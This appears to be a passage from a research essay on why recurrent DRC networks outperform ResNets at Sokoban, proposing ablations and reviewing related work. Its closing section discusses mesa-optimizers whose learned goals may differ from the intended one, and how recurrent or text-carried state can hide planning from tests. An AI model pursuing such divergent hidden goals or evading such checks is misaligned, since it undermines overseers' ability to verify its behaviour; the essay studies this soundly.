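The most useful missing experiment would train DRC(3,3) with its state reset at every move. The network would keep its gates, its ticks and its repeated input of the board, and would lose only the state carried between moves. If it then performed about as well as the ResNet, the carried state would explain most of the lead.

Researchers could then train a DRC(3,9) with the same reset. It would have the same number of weights as DRC(3,3) but make 27 updates per move, so any improvement would come from extra computation within the move rather than from memory. If it recovered most of the performance lost to the reset, that would be good evidence for serial depth. If it recovered little, the benefit of the state would more likely come from storing results or escaping loops.

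The opposite control would add memory without adding depth. Giving the ResNet its last few moves as extra input would let it detect when it was going in circles, while its serial depth would stay at 27 convolutions. A large improvement would suggest that the ordinary ResNet fails partly because it has no record of its recent moves.

A ResNet with shared weights would show how much the DRC gains from reusing weights, but the main Sokoban studies don't include one. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* found that reusing weights helped at equal effective depth, but on other tasks.

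The papers don't report a proper test of much deeper ResNets either. DeepMind tried several ResNet designs but gives results only for the best one, and the Cambridge ResNet has 48 convolutions but no reported success rate. Over a 30-move solution, DRC(3,3) has made an average of about 140 updates by the time it chooses each move. A ResNet with 140 convolutions of the usual size would need about six times as much computation per move as FAR.AI's ResNet. If it matched the DRC after equally long training, depth would look like the main difference between them. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a network that deep might be difficult to train.

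Researchers could test the depth explanation without new training, because FAR.AI has released both networks and the shortest solutions to the levels. The DRC has less serial depth than the ResNet on its first two moves and the same on its third. If depth is responsible for the DRC's lead, the lead should be small or absent on levels where the agent has to make a critical push almost immediately, and larger where it has a long walk first. To check this, researchers could group levels by the number of steps before the first push and compare the networks in each group. They would need to match the groups for difficulty, since levels with a long first walk may differ in other ways.

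### Evidence from other tasks

The idea that a recurrent network can learn a procedure and run it for longer on harder problems predates the recent work on Sokoban. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) examines how recurrent networks generalize from easy problems to hard ones. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2022) addresses "overthinking", the tendency of such networks to get worse when they run for too long. The DRC has a similar problem on one large level, which it solves with up to 16 thinking steps but fails with 32.

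Solving larger problems doesn't prove that a network has learned a correct general method. Taufeeque and colleagues cite *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), in which Knutson, Rabeendran and colleagues argue that such networks fail to generalize or implement correct algorithms. The DRC's failure on long zigzag levels is another reason for caution.

DeepMind's tests on Atari games suggest that the value of a grid-shaped memory depends on the task. DRC(3,3) did significantly better than a flat LSTM(3,3) on two of five games, *Asteroid* and *Up'n Down*, and about equally well on the others. It had 2.9 million parameters, compared with 13.7 million for the LSTM. For both kinds of memory, three layers with three ticks did better than one layer with one tick. The improvement could come from greater depth, more weights or more computation. The tests didn't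 include a ResNet, and each DRC result averages only two runs.

MiniPacman is a useful contrast with Sokoban because the ghosts keep changing the problem. Bush and colleagues at first found little evidence that a DRC playing it planned the whole game. They had more success when they limited their probes to the next 16 steps. The agent often seemed to plan a path to a nearby target, such as a power pill, and then changed large parts of it. Computation from earlier steps should therefore become outdated faster than in Sokoban, yet DeepMind's DRC learned MiniPacman faster than the ResNets and reached a higher score. Long chains of serial computation are unlikely to fully explain that lead, although the DRC also had twice as many parameters in this game.

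Deeper networks without memory can also do well in reinforcement learning, as in the humanoid experiment that Liu and colleagues plot. Depth within a single pass at least partly substitutes for recurrence on some tasks. How far this applies to Sokoban is still unknown.

### Memory and learned optimization

The question also matters for AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Their goals may differ from the one that training was meant to instil. The paper lists statefulness, the ability to keep information from one step to the next, among the conditions that favour mesa-optimizers.

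The Sokoban results don't justify ruling out a system as a planner just because its architecture lacks recurrence. FAR.AI's ResNet has no memory, but a probe can read its future pushes from its activations many moves ahead. Interventions on the Cambridge ResNet give preliminary evidence that such plans affect its moves. A feedforward network can form a plan within one pass and form it again on the next. Without recurrence, the network is limited in how much sequential computation it can do before a move, but 27 convolutions are enough for quite long plans.

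Recurrence isn't good evidence of learned optimization. The flat LSTM is recurrent, but it plays Sokoban poorly. Even the DRC, which forms plans and chooses between routes, hasn't been shown to predict the outcome of each plan and pick the best. Forming plans also doesn't show that a network has a goal of its own, and none of these experiments tested for a goal that conflicts with the reward.

Because a ResNet's output depends only on the current board, researchers can test its behaviour in a position without knowing what came before. A DRC may respond differently to the same board depending on its recurrent state, and a test that starts from an empty state could miss these differences.

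That advantage disappears if a feedforward network belongs to a larger system with a memory. For example, a language model without recurrent layers can write an intermediate conclusion and read it back when it produces the next word. Its chain of computation continues through the text, so anyone checking whether it plans has to consider the whole system, not just a single pass through the network.
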